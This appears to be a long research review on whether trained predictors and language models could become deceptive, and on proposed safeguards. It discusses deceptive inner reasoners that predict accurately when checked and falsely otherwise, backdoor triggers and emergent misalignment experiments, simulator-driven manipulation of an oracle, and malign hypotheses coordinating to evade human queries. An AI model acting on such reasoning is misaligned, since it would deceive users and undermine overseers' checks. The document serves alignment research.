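G is the number of bits needed to specify an honest aim, S is the number needed for the extra machinery for deception, and A is the number needed to rule out random aims that wouldn't motivate deception. The comparison is between G for the honest reasoner and S + A for the deceptive one, and the smaller total is favoured. If one random aim in a thousand would motivate deception, A is about 10. If S is 30 and G is 50, the deceptive reasoner is favoured by 10 bits, or about a thousand to one. If S is 60 instead, the honest reasoner is favoured by 20 bits, or about a million to one. For a predictor, G might be as low as 5, which would favour the honest reasoner in both cases. Nobody has measured any of these quantities in a network.

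Critics of Hubinger's reply objected that gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time, rather than searching through programs. They therefore thought that we could learn nothing about the result by counting programs of different lengths. They also saw the argument as a repackaging of Christiano's claims about the universal prior. Hubinger agreed that Solomonoff induction is a poor description of deep learning, but said that his criticism didn't depend on it. He was willing to count settings of a real network's parameters instead, but didn't think anyone understood them well enough to do this. The critics answered that he would then be making an empirical claim, that more settings lead to deception than to honesty, and that this could easily be false.

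Belrose and Pope have shown that the number of bad functions is not by itself a reason to expect training to find one. Hubinger has shown that a weighted count doesn't have to predict overfitting, so the success of neural networks doesn't refute an argument based on such a count. But he hasn't carried out that count for a real network, so his conclusion that deception is the default is only a guess.

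Deception also differs from overfitting in how it responds to more data. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay noted that moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. More varied data can expose a simple mistaken rule, but it wouldn't necessarily remove deception, because a capable deceptive network would notice the change and go for the coin wherever it was. This difference is a good reason not to infer too much from ordinary generalisation, but it assumes that the network is already capable of deception.

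### Does the route matter?

Even a correctly weighted count of finished networks could fail to predict which kind training produces, because gradient descent has to reach them in small steps. Training is path-dependent if early events affect which solution it reaches. Hubinger considers both the case where training is path-dependent and the case where it is not.

As evidence for high path dependence, he cites an experiment in which researchers trained copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same extra data. Some copies generalised in very similar ways and others in completely different ones. Repeated runs of reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it, can also vary widely, with some succeeding and others learning almost nothing.

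Hubinger cites grokking as evidence for low path dependence. In grokking, a network learning arithmetic seems to make no real progress for a long time and then settles on an exact method, so the early part of training seems to have had little effect on the result. Mingard and colleagues also found that gradient descent learned particular functions about as often as they would appear in a random sample of networks that fit the data, though this result is less informative about networks that learn their own features. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but considered both high and low path dependence plausible and expected reality to be messier than either.

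If the route does matter, we have to ask what each step does to the loss. Hubinger imagines a network that starts with rough proxies for what its developers want, such as going right to get the coin. There are then several ways for it to improve:

- Training could perfect the proxies before the network understands that it is in training. Hubinger considers this unlikely for a complicated objective, because each further correction helps less and learning about the world would usually reduce the loss faster.
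- Training could replace the proxies with a pointer to the network's own knowledge of what the developers want. He thinks this is easier, but getting the pointer exactly right may also take many corrections. He compares it to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually but not always its mother.
- Training could turn the proxies into long-term goals. If the network can already plan and understands its situation, it will work out that it should behave well for now. Everything it knows about the developers' wishes will immediately improve its performance.

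Hubinger thinks the last change is the shortest step to good performance. After this change, the model's goal no longer affects the loss, so gradient descent has little tendency to correct the goal.

The order in which a deceptive predictor's parts develop is crucial. If a network had a long-term goal but didn't yet understand that it was in training, the goal would give it no reason to predict well, and acting on it would probably increase the loss. A partly developed planner might not improve prediction either. The test for unchecked cases would be even harder to develop gradually, because it doesn't reduce the loss at any stage. It would have to require almost nothing beyond abilities that training had developed for other purposes.

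*Scheming AIs* also discusses how a network could acquire an ambitious long-term goal by accident, perhaps before it understands its situation, and only later realise that the goal gives it a reason to behave well in training. On this route, the goal doesn't have to improve performance from the start. But it does have to persist until the network realises this, and training can weaken it whenever it makes performance worse.

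### What is special about prediction?

Much of this argument was designed for agents with complicated objectives. Hubinger himself guesses, without much confidence, that training language models only to predict text won't make them deceptive. The objective is so simple that gradient descent may be able to build it into the network directly. There would then be little gap between what the network understands about its task and what it does, and adopting a long-term goal would not quickly improve its performance.

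Training on existing text also scores every token separately, and the gradient for each token points towards whatever change would have made that token more probable. Nothing in this process rewards the predictor for caring about what happens after the document ends. An agent, by contrast, may take hundreds of actions before it receives a single reward, so its training has to encourage some kind of planning over that period.

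The answer is also fixed in advance, because someone has already written the next word. An agent can sometimes raise its score by interfering with its measurement, but a predictor can't make its forecast come true, and its output doesn't normally change the data it sees next. A lie during training can therefore only increase the loss, so an inner reasoner with another aim has to wait throughout training for an opportunity to pursue it.

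Hubinger's doubts are mainly about situational awareness, meaning a network's understanding that it is a network in training. A network needs general knowledge of machine learning to predict research papers, but it isn't obvious that applying this knowledge to itself would help it predict text. He expects situational awareness to become useful eventually, for example because a network could answer some questions about machine learning by examining itself, but he can't say when. An agent that has to act in the world would need it much earlier.

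Some predictions go unchecked however carefully developers score the training text. After training stops, people don't compare most of the network's predictions with the truth, and they can't check predictions about a plan that nobody carries out. If developers train a later network on text that an earlier one wrote, the earlier network's output changes the training data, and the later network's training could count a false statement as the correct answer.

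Continuing to train the network while people use it wouldn't remove the problem. Hubinger expects that some system will eventually be able to do catastrophic damage before further training can correct it. He suggests treating everything up to that point as training, since an honest system and a deceptive one would behave the same way until then.

Training doesn't always reward truth, even in the cases it scores. An accurate predictor gives a popular mistake a high probability if the document contains it, and it predicts the lies of a dishonest character in a novel. This doesn't make it deceptive, because it is doing what training selected it to do. False statements from a language model are therefore poor evidence of a hidden aim unless we can rule out accurate imitation.

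### General and conditional solutions

A deceptive predictor follows a conditional rule, predicting accurately in cases that are checked and falsely in some others. If training strongly favoured rules that apply everywhere, it would be less likely to produce a conditional rule like this. Some evidence on this comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a small set of examples.

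Fine-tuning a language model on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure computer code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. This is called emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) reports that experts surveyed before the discovery was published had not expected it. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues later argued that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to the training task. Taken alone, this suggests that models trained by gradient descent may learn "behave badly" more easily than "behave badly only when writing code".

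Li and colleagues found a more gradual pattern. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They then asked each model 822 questions, drawn from real conversations, that it could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Another language model rated how evil the answers were from 0 to 100. Before fine-tuning, the researchers had measured how far each question was from the training examples in the model's internal representations.

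The further away a question was, the less evil the answers tended to be. The average rank correlation was −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering), compared with only −0.07 for the original models. The relationship for individual questions is probably weaker, because the researchers averaged the ratings in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the network layer with the strongest correlation. The ratings also correlated only moderately with human judgments, at about 0.6. Still, the results fit neither a rule that applies equally everywhere nor one confined to the training task.

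When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. They also looked for the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to misalignment. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 in one model, where 1 means identical. The directions from medical advice and insecure code were essentially unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Misalignment may therefore be several tendencies that depend on the training data, rather than the one general tendency it appears to be.

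Training can also produce a model that misbehaves only under much more specific conditions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three methods for reducing emergent misalignment. All three reduced or eliminated it on the usual tests, but the model could still be misaligned when prompts contained cues from the original training context. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, one of the researchers, describes a model trained on harmful seafood recipes mixed with normal recipes for other food. The model behaved normally in general, but became misaligned when a prompt mentioned the sea, even if the prompt had nothing to do with cooking.

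In that experiment, the normal recipes could have taught the model when not to misbehave. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* tests whether a model needs such harmless examples to limit its misbehaviour to prompts with a trigger. Earlier work had used 97% harmless examples and 3% harmful ones with a trigger. The new experiments fine-tuned three families of models on only harmful examples, all with triggers. Misbehaviour still fell from baseline rates of between 9.5% and 23.5% when the trigger was absent. But unlike a network learning to predict text from scratch, these models had already learned to behave well before fine-tuning, so they could return to that behaviour when there was no trigger.

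Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, identified internal features that seem to correspond to characters, of which a "toxic persona" had the strongest control over the misbehaviour. A few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour, although the seafood experiment shows why the tendency may remain despite normal results on standard tests. Li and colleagues dispute the persona explanation. They found that a model's answers became less evil with distance from the training data after fine-tuning, but not when a prompt made the model play an evil character.

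These experiments show that gradient descent can learn either kind of solution, depending on the data. In the seafood experiment, the data supplied the condition, because the topic distinguished harmful recipes from normal ones. The models trained only on harmful examples had no such contrast, yet their misbehaviour still depended on the trigger, so a model can learn a condition without seeing examples where it doesn't apply. But in both experiments, training rewarded misbehaviour when the cue was present. Ordinary training on text has no examples in which a false prediction scores better, so the data contain no such cue. An inner reasoner would have to produce the condition by itself, and none of these experiments tests whether one would.

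### Planted deception and misbehaving agents

Researchers can train a model to behave well until it sees a trigger. This shows that a network can represent such a rule, and that small updates can produce it when the training data reward it. In these experiments, misbehaving when the trigger appears reduces the model's loss. A deceptive predictor, by contrast, would be trained on data that reward accuracy in every case. If a planted rule survived further training, that would be relevant to whether deception lasts once it exists, but we would learn little from it about how often deception arises.

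Misconduct by agents trained on reward is also a different case, because when an agent gets a high score by exploiting a mistake in how developers measure success, training directly reinforces the exploit. Rewarding results that take many steps to achieve also favours planning and longer-term aims. In Qureshi's summary, such exploits may indicate that a model is partly motivated to maximise its training reward, separately from the helpful character it usually presents. A predictor of existing text cannot exploit its score in a comparable way.

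After training a model to predict text, however, most companies train it further, often by rewarding answers that people like. Hubinger's optimism about pure prediction doesn't extend to this later stage, because an objective such as winning human approval may be much harder to specify than predicting the next token. If a deployed model turned out to be deceptive, researchers would have to examine copies saved before this stage to find out whether training on prediction alone had made it deceptive.

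## Could a network be swayed by reasoning about simulators?

Even an honest predictor could mislead its users if it concluded that it was probably in a simulation and forecast what the simulators would show it. Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* partly blames the universal prior's strange notion of simplicity, but in a review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the danger extends to many other kinds of powerful AI systems. A real AI could not simulate other universes exactly because they are too large, so it would have to reason about them approximately. The ideal predictor can simulate them all, which makes it convenient to analyse but also gives the impression that the danger depends on Solomonoff induction. Kosoy leaves the formal analysis of a limited reasoner for later and explains the idea with a story.

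### The summoned being

A being wakes in a chalk circle. It has language and reasoning skills but no memories. Seven wizards explain that they have summoned it to repair a weakness in the fabric of their world before monsters break through. The spell has made the being want to help, and it soon understands the world's laws far better than the local scholars. But it can't explain why it is the summoned being and not one of the wizards, a village milkmaid or a clump of seawater.

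The being wants a theory that accounts for its own observations, which depend on who it is as well as on the laws of nature. It therefore studies which simple universes produce intelligent life and what their civilisations tend to do, a subject Kosoy calls metacosmology. It can estimate averages across these universes, though it can't predict any of them in detail. It finds that many civilisations would be inclined to simulate a world like this one from the being's point of view. The simulation hypothesis explains very well why the being has its particular viewpoint, though it does little to explain the world's laws.

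In Kosoy's main ending, the being sets out to serve the simulators. In an alternative ending, it works out how they will alter the simulation and expects the world to depart from its apparent laws. A predictor that reached this conclusion would use it in its forecasts.

Kosoy thinks the argument needs only a preference for simple explanations, enough reasoning power to do metacosmology, and hypotheses stated directly in terms of the system's own inputs and actions. Kosoy calls systems with such hypotheses "cartesian". Any powerful learner needs some preference for simple explanations, so Kosoy applies the argument to speed priors and neural networks too. A speed prior penalises a program that runs a universe, but the summoned being only draws conclusions about what the inhabitants would do, which may take far less computation. Kosoy also considers it very dangerous to rely on an AI being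 too weak for metacosmology, since that protection would disappear as the AI improved.

### Bridge rules

Physical laws predict an observer's inputs only when combined with a bridge rule that connects the world to those inputs. For a language model, the bridge rule would have to locate Earth and the internet, then describe how developers collect web pages, filter them and cut them into tokens, which could take many bits. Simulators can make the bridge rule for their own world short by writing the data somewhere easy to describe, just as the agents in Christiano's argument choose a simple output channel.

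However, the simulators also have to choose which data to write. As with the ideal predictor, they gain an advantage only if targeting important forecasts saves more bits than it takes to specify their world and bridge rule.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, deny that simulators have this advantage. Simulators who pick an important place at random are unlikely to pick the right one, so the simulator hypothesis also needs extra information to specify the location. They repeat Cohen's earlier point that a hypothesis could target important decisions without containing any agents. They think such a hypothesis would be simpler, because intelligent beings don't automatically want to carry out a resource-intensive scheme whose success they can never verify. They add that if simulators were the simpler explanation, people should believe it about their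 own lives too.

Christiano replies that a hypothesis without agents would be too long. This seems weaker for a network, because it learns from text what an important decision is and could use that concept in either hypothesis. Kosoy answers the point about people's own lives by arguing that the conclusion depends on who is reasoning. Simulators would have little reason to target a milkmaid, so the simulation hypothesis explains her observations less well than it explains the summoned being's.

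### Matolcsi's oracle

David Matolcsi's 2024 post *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* makes the case without comparing program lengths. Matolcsi imagines a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. Humanity is in a dispute with a neighbouring alien civilisation. It asks the oracle how likely its president is to approve of the decision ten years later if humanity goes to war, and if it gives in to the aliens' demands. On the ordinary evidence, war is more likely to satisfy the president. The oracle then reasons as follows:

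1. A simulation that contains only the oracle and its inputs is cheap, so there could be millions of simulated decisions like this for every real one.
2. The oracle is therefore probably in a simulation.
3. A natural reason to run such simulations is to influence real oracles that reason in this way.
4. The aliens' values are probably more common among civilisations than humanity's, so the simulators probably want humanity to give in.
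5. They would therefore show the oracle a satisfied president if humanity gave in and a dissatisfied one if it went to war.

The oracle answers that giving in is more likely to win the president's approval, and this is its honest forecast given what it believes about its situation.

Solomonoff induction matters here only if the universe is infinite. There would then be infinitely many real and simulated oracles, and the oracle would need a way to weight them, such as the universal prior. Simulators could then gain influence by running one simulation in a place with a very short description instead of running millions. But they could also live in a universe much like ours and run more simulations. The oracle doesn't have to compute the universal prior, since reasonable guesses about other civilisations are enough. This avoids much of nostalgebraist's objection about agents who try to influence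 a prior they can't compute.

Matolcsi thinks the humans went wrong partly because their evidence differs from the oracle's. A simulation of the oracle alone contains no farmers, so a farmer on a planet that passes to the aliens has much less reason than the oracle to think he is in a simulation. The humans also asked for a probability when they should have considered where their decision matters most. Suppose there are a million simulated decisions for every real one, but the real decision controls a trillion times the resources of each simulated one. The real decision then controls a million times the resources of all the simulated ones combined. People who care about the total outcome should therefore act as if they are in the real world, even if they think the chance of this is only one in a million.

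Matolcsi applies this to his own life. While writing the post, he thought he was probably in a simulation that would soon end, perhaps with a message of thanks in the sky. But he wouldn't have bet $100 on seeing the message, because money is worth far more if the world carries on.

A slight suspicion that it is in a simulation would not change the oracle's advice. Suppose the ordinary evidence gives the president a 90% chance of approving after a war and a 20% chance after giving in. Even if every simulator sides with the aliens, the oracle will recommend giving in only if it is more than about 41% sure that it is in one of their simulations. If it is 99% sure but thinks that only 51% of simulators side with the aliens, it forecasts about a 51% chance of approval after giving in and 49% after a war. Giving in now ranks higher, but people who expected a clear answer would probably notice that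 something was wrong.

One commenter doubted that the oracle could learn anything useful about the simulators' values, since civilisations with almost any values would want computing power. Matolcsi replied that a superintelligent AI could probably learn something, perhaps by running simulations itself. He also thinks that simulators of every kind would like people to hand power to an AI that works out what its possible simulators want and then does it. Cole Wyeth at first thought such arguments were too informal to rely on, but he later changed his mind, as described earlier.

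Another commenter objected that the oracle is defective, because its makers want to know what will happen in the real world and a well-designed oracle would ignore how well it predicts in simulations. Matolcsi agrees that training won't produce an oracle like his, and says that probably none of this matters in practice in the intermediate term. Whether a trained predictor would have the same defect depends on what it has learned to predict.

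### What is a language model predicting?

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "cameras" for the procedure that turns events in the world into a language model's training data. A model might represent this as a fixed physical procedure and predict what it would record. Its world model could then include simulations without their affecting its predictions, because a simulated web scraper is a different camera. A model might instead treat the source of its data as unknown and, like the ideal predictor, consider anything that could have produced the same tokens, including simulations.

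A future misaligned AI could exploit this by running many simulations of the model, which Hubinger and colleagues call anthropic capture. The model might think from the start that it is probably in a simulation, or a strange prompt might make it suspect so. For example, a prompt might describe a true random number generator that produces exactly the number its users need. This would be very unlikely in the real world, but simulators could easily arrange it.

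A misaligned superintelligence could also affect the predictions from inside our own world, by writing the text that the model is predicting. Suppose users ask the model to continue a document that is dated one year from now and contains a full solution to AI alignment. The model assigns a one in ten million chance that people will write such a document by then, and a one in a million chance that a superintelligence will exist and publish something that looks like a solution to manipulate readers. By these estimates, a superintelligence is ten times more likely than people to have written the document, so the model will mostly predict manipulative text.

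For this to happen, the model only has to understand that a superintelligence could exist. Its training data need not contain any text by one, and the model need not be superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare such a model to a human researcher who tries to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would. Nobody should trust that person's advice, even though they have only human abilities.

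A fixed understanding of the cameras doesn't solve this problem, because a real web scraper would collect whatever a real superintelligence published. Users could reduce the risk by asking about a time before any such AI existed, but this wouldn't help against simulators, who can simulate any date and reproduce any evidence users put in a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues therefore doubt that careful prompting can prevent anthropic capture. *Making inner alignment as easy as possible*, a later part of the same work, lists a fixed, physical understanding of the cameras among the properties they want a predictor to have.

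### Do models reason about the source of their text?

Kosoy and Matolcsi both argue from stories. Hubinger and colleagues report observations of early language models, though these concern authors and dates, not simulators. A version of GPT-3.5 wrote an essay about the future of AI and ended it by stating that an AI writer had written it. The model may have inferred this from the style of its own text. But its developers had already fine-tuned it to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

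The researchers also asked the model whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often accepted an article with an earlier date but rejected the same article when the date was after 2022. However, it sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 and accepted the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report dated July of snow in New York. The model's judgements depended on the date, but not in a way that suggests careful reasoning.

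A model's fluent writing about living in a simulation is little evidence either, because the model could be imitating the many essays people have written on the subject. A better test would give a model the same forecasting questions with and without signs that an important decision depends on the answer. If reasoning about manipulative simulators swayed the model, its forecasts about ordinary matters should shift towards answers that benefit the simulators when the stakes were high. Researchers would still have to rule out simpler explanations for the shift, such as a tendency to be more cautious about serious questions.

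### Would the belief change what a system does?

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied to Kosoy that the summoned being reasons differently from people and has a single, abstract desire to help whoever summoned it. People learn about the world from many observations, and separately learn from examples which things are good. A being that learned this way would want to help El'Azar, the leader of the wizards, as well as wanting to help its summoner and save the world. If it came to believe that El'Azar wasn't its real summoner, these motives would conflict, and Byrnes expects it would act on the concrete desire to help El'Azar. He is confident that no metacosmological argument could persuade him to stab his family.

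Kosoy asked Byrnes to imagine being highly confident that the simulators would send his whole family to hell unless he stabbed them, and to heaven if he did. People already accept surgery and vaccines, which also seem harmful to someone who doesn't know the reasons for them. Byrnes answered that he couldn't imagine being more than 95% confident in any such argument, because he would still doubt whether metacosmology was the right thing to think about. Kosoy thought this was only because nobody yet knows any metacosmology. If it explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain, people might take it much more seriously.

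Byrnes was discussing an AI with motives, so his point needs some adapting for a predictor. Training ties a network's forecasts to concrete patterns, such as what usually follows reports of cracks in a dam. A belief about simulators would have to override those patterns, and a network might be able to state the belief without changing its forecasts. This seems a good reason to doubt that today's training methods produce a network that such beliefs would sway. The argument is weaker for a network that works out its forecasts through explicit general reasoning, since such reasoning is useful because it can override familiar patterns.

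Byrnes also asked whether Kosoy would come to believe the simulators' story after enough thought. If not, he saw no reason why an intelligent AI should. Kosoy again answered that the AI has a different viewpoint, so its user could correctly reject a conclusion that the AI finds convincing. Kosoy thinks a system like the summoned being might learn to describe the world without putting itself at the centre. But it would do this through an inner reasoner, which might have its own goal.

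A system might also believe in the simulators but refuse to be influenced by them, as a person might refuse to give in to blackmail. Christiano thought this would work for a system that chooses actions by their consequences. It could accept that simulators probably control what it will observe next, yet choose its actions mainly for the worlds where those actions matter. A pure predictor can't do this, because its task is to state what it expects to observe. If it ignored simulators it believed in, it would expect its forecasts to be less accurate. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training a predictor to resist blackmail would probably make it more like an agent, which they are trying to avoid.

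### Why would training reward such reasoning?

Simulators don't interrupt the training text, so predicting interruptions can only increase a network's loss. If a network assigned a 1% probability to an interruption at every token, its loss would rise by about 0.0145 bits per token, or 14.5 billion bits over a trillion tokens. Training would strongly discourage this. But predicting interruptions only before rare, momentous decisions would add almost nothing to the loss, because the training text would contain few or no such cases.

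The shorter bridge rule may not help the network either. A language model has to encode how people write and which kinds of page end up in its data, because this information improves its predictions on nearly every document. It would need the same information if it treated those documents as copies made by simulators, so the simulator hypothesis wouldn't free any parameters.

Hubinger and colleagues hope that a network won't devote capacity to keeping track of simulations, since it doesn't need to do this to perform well in training. But they worry that training might instead produce a very general method of searching for explanations. Such a method would consider simulators even though training never rewarded it for doing so, just as someone who learns to solve crimes can also invent conspiracy theories.

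Cohen and Hutter give a further reason to doubt that the question would come up. During training, information flows from the world to the network, and the network never observes itself affecting the world. A reasoner inside it can therefore predict well without considering what happens after its current calculation. It also doesn't need any belief about what it is. Existing planning algorithms have no such belief and don't seem to perform worse as a result. The summoned being went wrong by asking why it was that particular observer, but next-token prediction doesn't require answering that question.

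One of Matolcsi's commenters expected later training to discourage such reasoning more directly. An AI that took simulators seriously would be open to absurd threats, such as a user claiming to be a simulator who will torture everyone unless the AI writes a racial slur. The commenter expected companies to train their models to ignore these threats long before the models become superhuman. That training could teach a general distrust of arguments about simulators, but it might only teach the model not to obey users who make threats, and no one threatens Matolcsi's oracle. It reaches its conclusion on its own while answering an ordinary question about whether a president will be satisfied.

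## Which remedies have been proposed, and do they work for networks?

Training a network to ignore supposed simulators would address only one form of the problem. Christiano wanted to remove what he saw as the cause, which is that an inner reasoner can have a better prior than the system around it.

### Letting people supply the prior

Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, considers developers who have a huge set of past questions with known answers and want forecasts for the coming years. They would normally train a network on the past questions and apply it to the new ones. The network's inductive bias would then determine which learned patterns it applies to the new questions.

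In Christiano's scheme, people decide this. A text Z, at first a few pages long, states background assumptions, such as how to extrapolate a trend. People judge how plausible Z is, and they also answer individual questions on the assumption that Z is true. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, so nobody has to read all the data. The developers then search for the Z that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

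where the sum runs over the past questions x and their answers y. This is Bayes' rule with people's judgements as the prior and the likelihood. Suppose people give one text a prior of 2^(−20), and its predictions lose 500 bits on the past questions, for a total of 520. A less plausible text with a prior of 2^(−60) that loses only 400 bits has a total of 460, so it wins.

People then use the winning text to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a network learns from their answers how to answer the rest. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* presents a simplified version of *Learning the prior*, with dog breeds as its example. If every husky in the training photographs is on snow, a network might learn to identify huskies by the snow. People would find it implausible that snow makes a dog a husky, so a text describing the dog itself should win.

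If people's judgements supplied a prior as good as an inner reasoner's, the reasoner's prior would give it no advantage. But the scheme still relies on networks to imitate those judgements. In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a network that learns from N human answers and then answers 10N more questions from the same pool. The network has no way to distinguish training questions from later ones, but it could give a catastrophic answer to each question with a probability of 1 in 10N. It would then have about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers in training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that random sampling guarantees only average quality, so developers would need something else to prevent rare failures. He still saw progress, because developers would at least know what a good answer looked like.

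Another commenter asked how a possibly malign prior could be used to learn a safe one. Any agent able to influence the imitating networks would also want to corrupt the learned prior and make it look safe under inspection. The objection seems strong if the networks are already deceptive. The scheme gives people a better standard for generalisation, but it assumes that training can produce honest imitators.

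It also assumes that people can judge a text containing as much knowledge as a network could learn from the same data. Christiano suggested that the text might be trillions of words long, with another network producing any word on request. People would judge it with help from AI systems, for example by watching two of them debate what the text implies about a question.

He later moved away from this idea and came to expect that Z would have to be about as large as the network's parameters and look a lot like them, which might only restate the original problem. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes similar doubts from other researchers. One of them, Beth Barnes, said they had nothing in mind that seemed like it would work. The post also suggests that the scheme may turn into interpretability research, since a readable Z would require a readable account of what a network has learned. Nobody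 can yet produce such an account for a large network.

### Acting only when the leading hypotheses agree

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that the prior may contain malign hypotheses and try to stop them from controlling the output. Their system, the imitator, learns to act as a particular person would. Each hypothesis is a model of that person, and the imitator updates the models' weights by Bayes' rule whenever the person acts.

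The imitator ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it, where α is a small threshold. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the person with the remaining probability. Suppose one kept model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.4, takes the second with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.3.

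A malign model therefore can't make the imitator do something that an honest leading model rules out. If the malign model predicts such an action, the imitator asks the person, and the answer counts as evidence against the malign model.

Let w be the prior weight of the true model of the person. Cohen and colleagues prove that

P(the true model is among the leaders at every step) ≥ 1 − α/w.

If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, this probability is at least 99.9%. They also limit how often the imitator asks. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most

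|A| × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12).

Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking must fall towards zero. By a further theorem, an event that would be extremely unlikely if the person chose the actions remains unlikely if the imitator chooses them. This requires that the true model stay among the top-ranked models and that the world respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

In a toy example, the imitator recommends restaurants to a travel agency's three fussy clients. It considers 531,441 models of the employee it is imitating, with α set to 10^(−14). Each run had 32,768 steps, and roughly 12,000 of them required a recommendation. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left.

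The theorems guarantee much less than this. If the models in the toy example start with equal weights, the upper bound on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10^50, but the sum could not exceed 32,768 in a run that short. The theorem about unlikely events is also very loose. With two possible actions, 1,000 steps, w at one in a million and α at one in a billion, it rules out nothing unless the person's own probability of causing the event is below about 10^(−10^13). Cohen expects that much tighter bounds are provable.

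The method also needs someone who can answer when the hypotheses disagree. This is easy in imitation, because the person being imitated can always say what they would do. In an unchecked case, such as a forecast about a dam that nobody will build, no one can supply the true answer. The predictor could withhold its forecast when its hypotheses disagree, but it would not learn which of them was wrong.

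### How far behind can the honest hypothesis be?

The guarantee requires the true model to be on the list and α to be smaller than that model's prior weight. Cohen and colleagues call these requirements the main weaknesses of their results. They can't say in general how to choose α, and they expect that a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly.

A threshold of one in a billion is about 2^(−30), so the honest hypothesis stays among the leaders only if its weight is within about 30 bits of the combined weight of the malign hypotheses ranked above it. If it is 25 bits behind, its disagreement still triggers a question, but at 40 bits the imitator excludes it, and the malign hypotheses can agree on a false answer without triggering one.

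Christiano thought the gap could easily be larger than 30 bits. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, where Cohen presented the results, Christiano said he wouldn't be surprised if an honest model took 100 more bits to specify than a malign one when both were a trillion bits long, a difference of one part in ten billion. A gap of 100 bits would require a threshold below 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30), which would make the factor α^(−3) in the limit on asking about 10^90. Cohen's best guess was that the honest model would be shorter, since a malign model has to compute the truth and also when to lie.

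Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about how many questions the imitator would have to ask. If the honest model is 100 bits longer than a malign one, there may be about 2^100 malign models ahead of it, because adding junk bits to the shorter model produces many variants. If each of them lies at a different moment, the imitator has to ask about each lie separately. Cohen replied that malign models have no reason to spread out their lies. Each would choose a moment when a lie was especially valuable, and a single answer would expose every model that lied at that moment. Christiano answered that a billion competent malign models facing someone willing to ask only a billion questions should do at least as well as the billionth-best opportunity to deceive allows. Neither proved his case, but both accepted that the number of questions depends on how much more weight the malign models have than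 the honest one.

Kosoy sketched a different rule for yes-or-no predictions with no randomness. Suppose the malign hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε, and the true hypothesis has a weight of at least δ. The system answers if the hypotheses favouring one answer outweigh the others by more than ε, or if all remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise it asks for the answer. The malign hypotheses can't produce a margin greater than ε by themselves, so the system is safe if following the non-malign hypotheses is safe. It asks roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. This may be practical if ε/δ is 1,000, but Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more.

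He also pointed out that efficient learning methods probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so running all the plausible ones could multiply the computation needed for each prediction by ε/δ. If many systems used the same rule, they might all pause for human input at the same moment, perhaps when people most needed them to act.

### Can separately trained networks stand in for the hypotheses?

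Since gradient descent produces only one network, the obvious substitute for a list of hypotheses is to train several networks from different random starting weights and have people step in when the networks disagree. Kosoy suggested this and adding noise to training in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*.

Hubinger doubted that the networks would differ enough. He cited strong evidence that networks from the same basic training process behave in highly correlated ways, and that larger networks tend to differ less. The copies of BERT that he later cited as evidence for path dependence are evidence against his doubt. But they differed on fairly simple questions of language, and random starting weights might still have little effect on whether a network contains an inner reasoner. The networks share an architecture, a loss and training data, so if these favour a malign reasoner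 in one network, they probably favour one in the others too.

Suppose one training run in ten produces a malign network. If the runs were independent, the chance that all five networks in a group were malign would be 1 in 100,000. If a shared cause made either all of them malign or none, the chance would still be 1 in 10.

Sampling also does badly when honest networks are rare. If training favoured malign networks by a thousand to one (about 10 bits), developers would need about 3,000 independent runs for a 95% chance of getting an honest one. Cohen and colleagues' Bayesian imitator avoids this problem, because a threshold of one in a billion would keep an honest hypothesis with a thousandth of the weight.

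Malign networks might still expose each other, since networks with different aims would often make different false predictions. The theorem doesn't cover this case. Hubinger also raised the possibility that malign hypotheses would cooperate, predicting accurately until the honest hypothesis had dropped out of the leading group and then making false predictions together. Cohen thought this unlikely because the hypotheses can't communicate and each could gain by making a false prediction before the others did.

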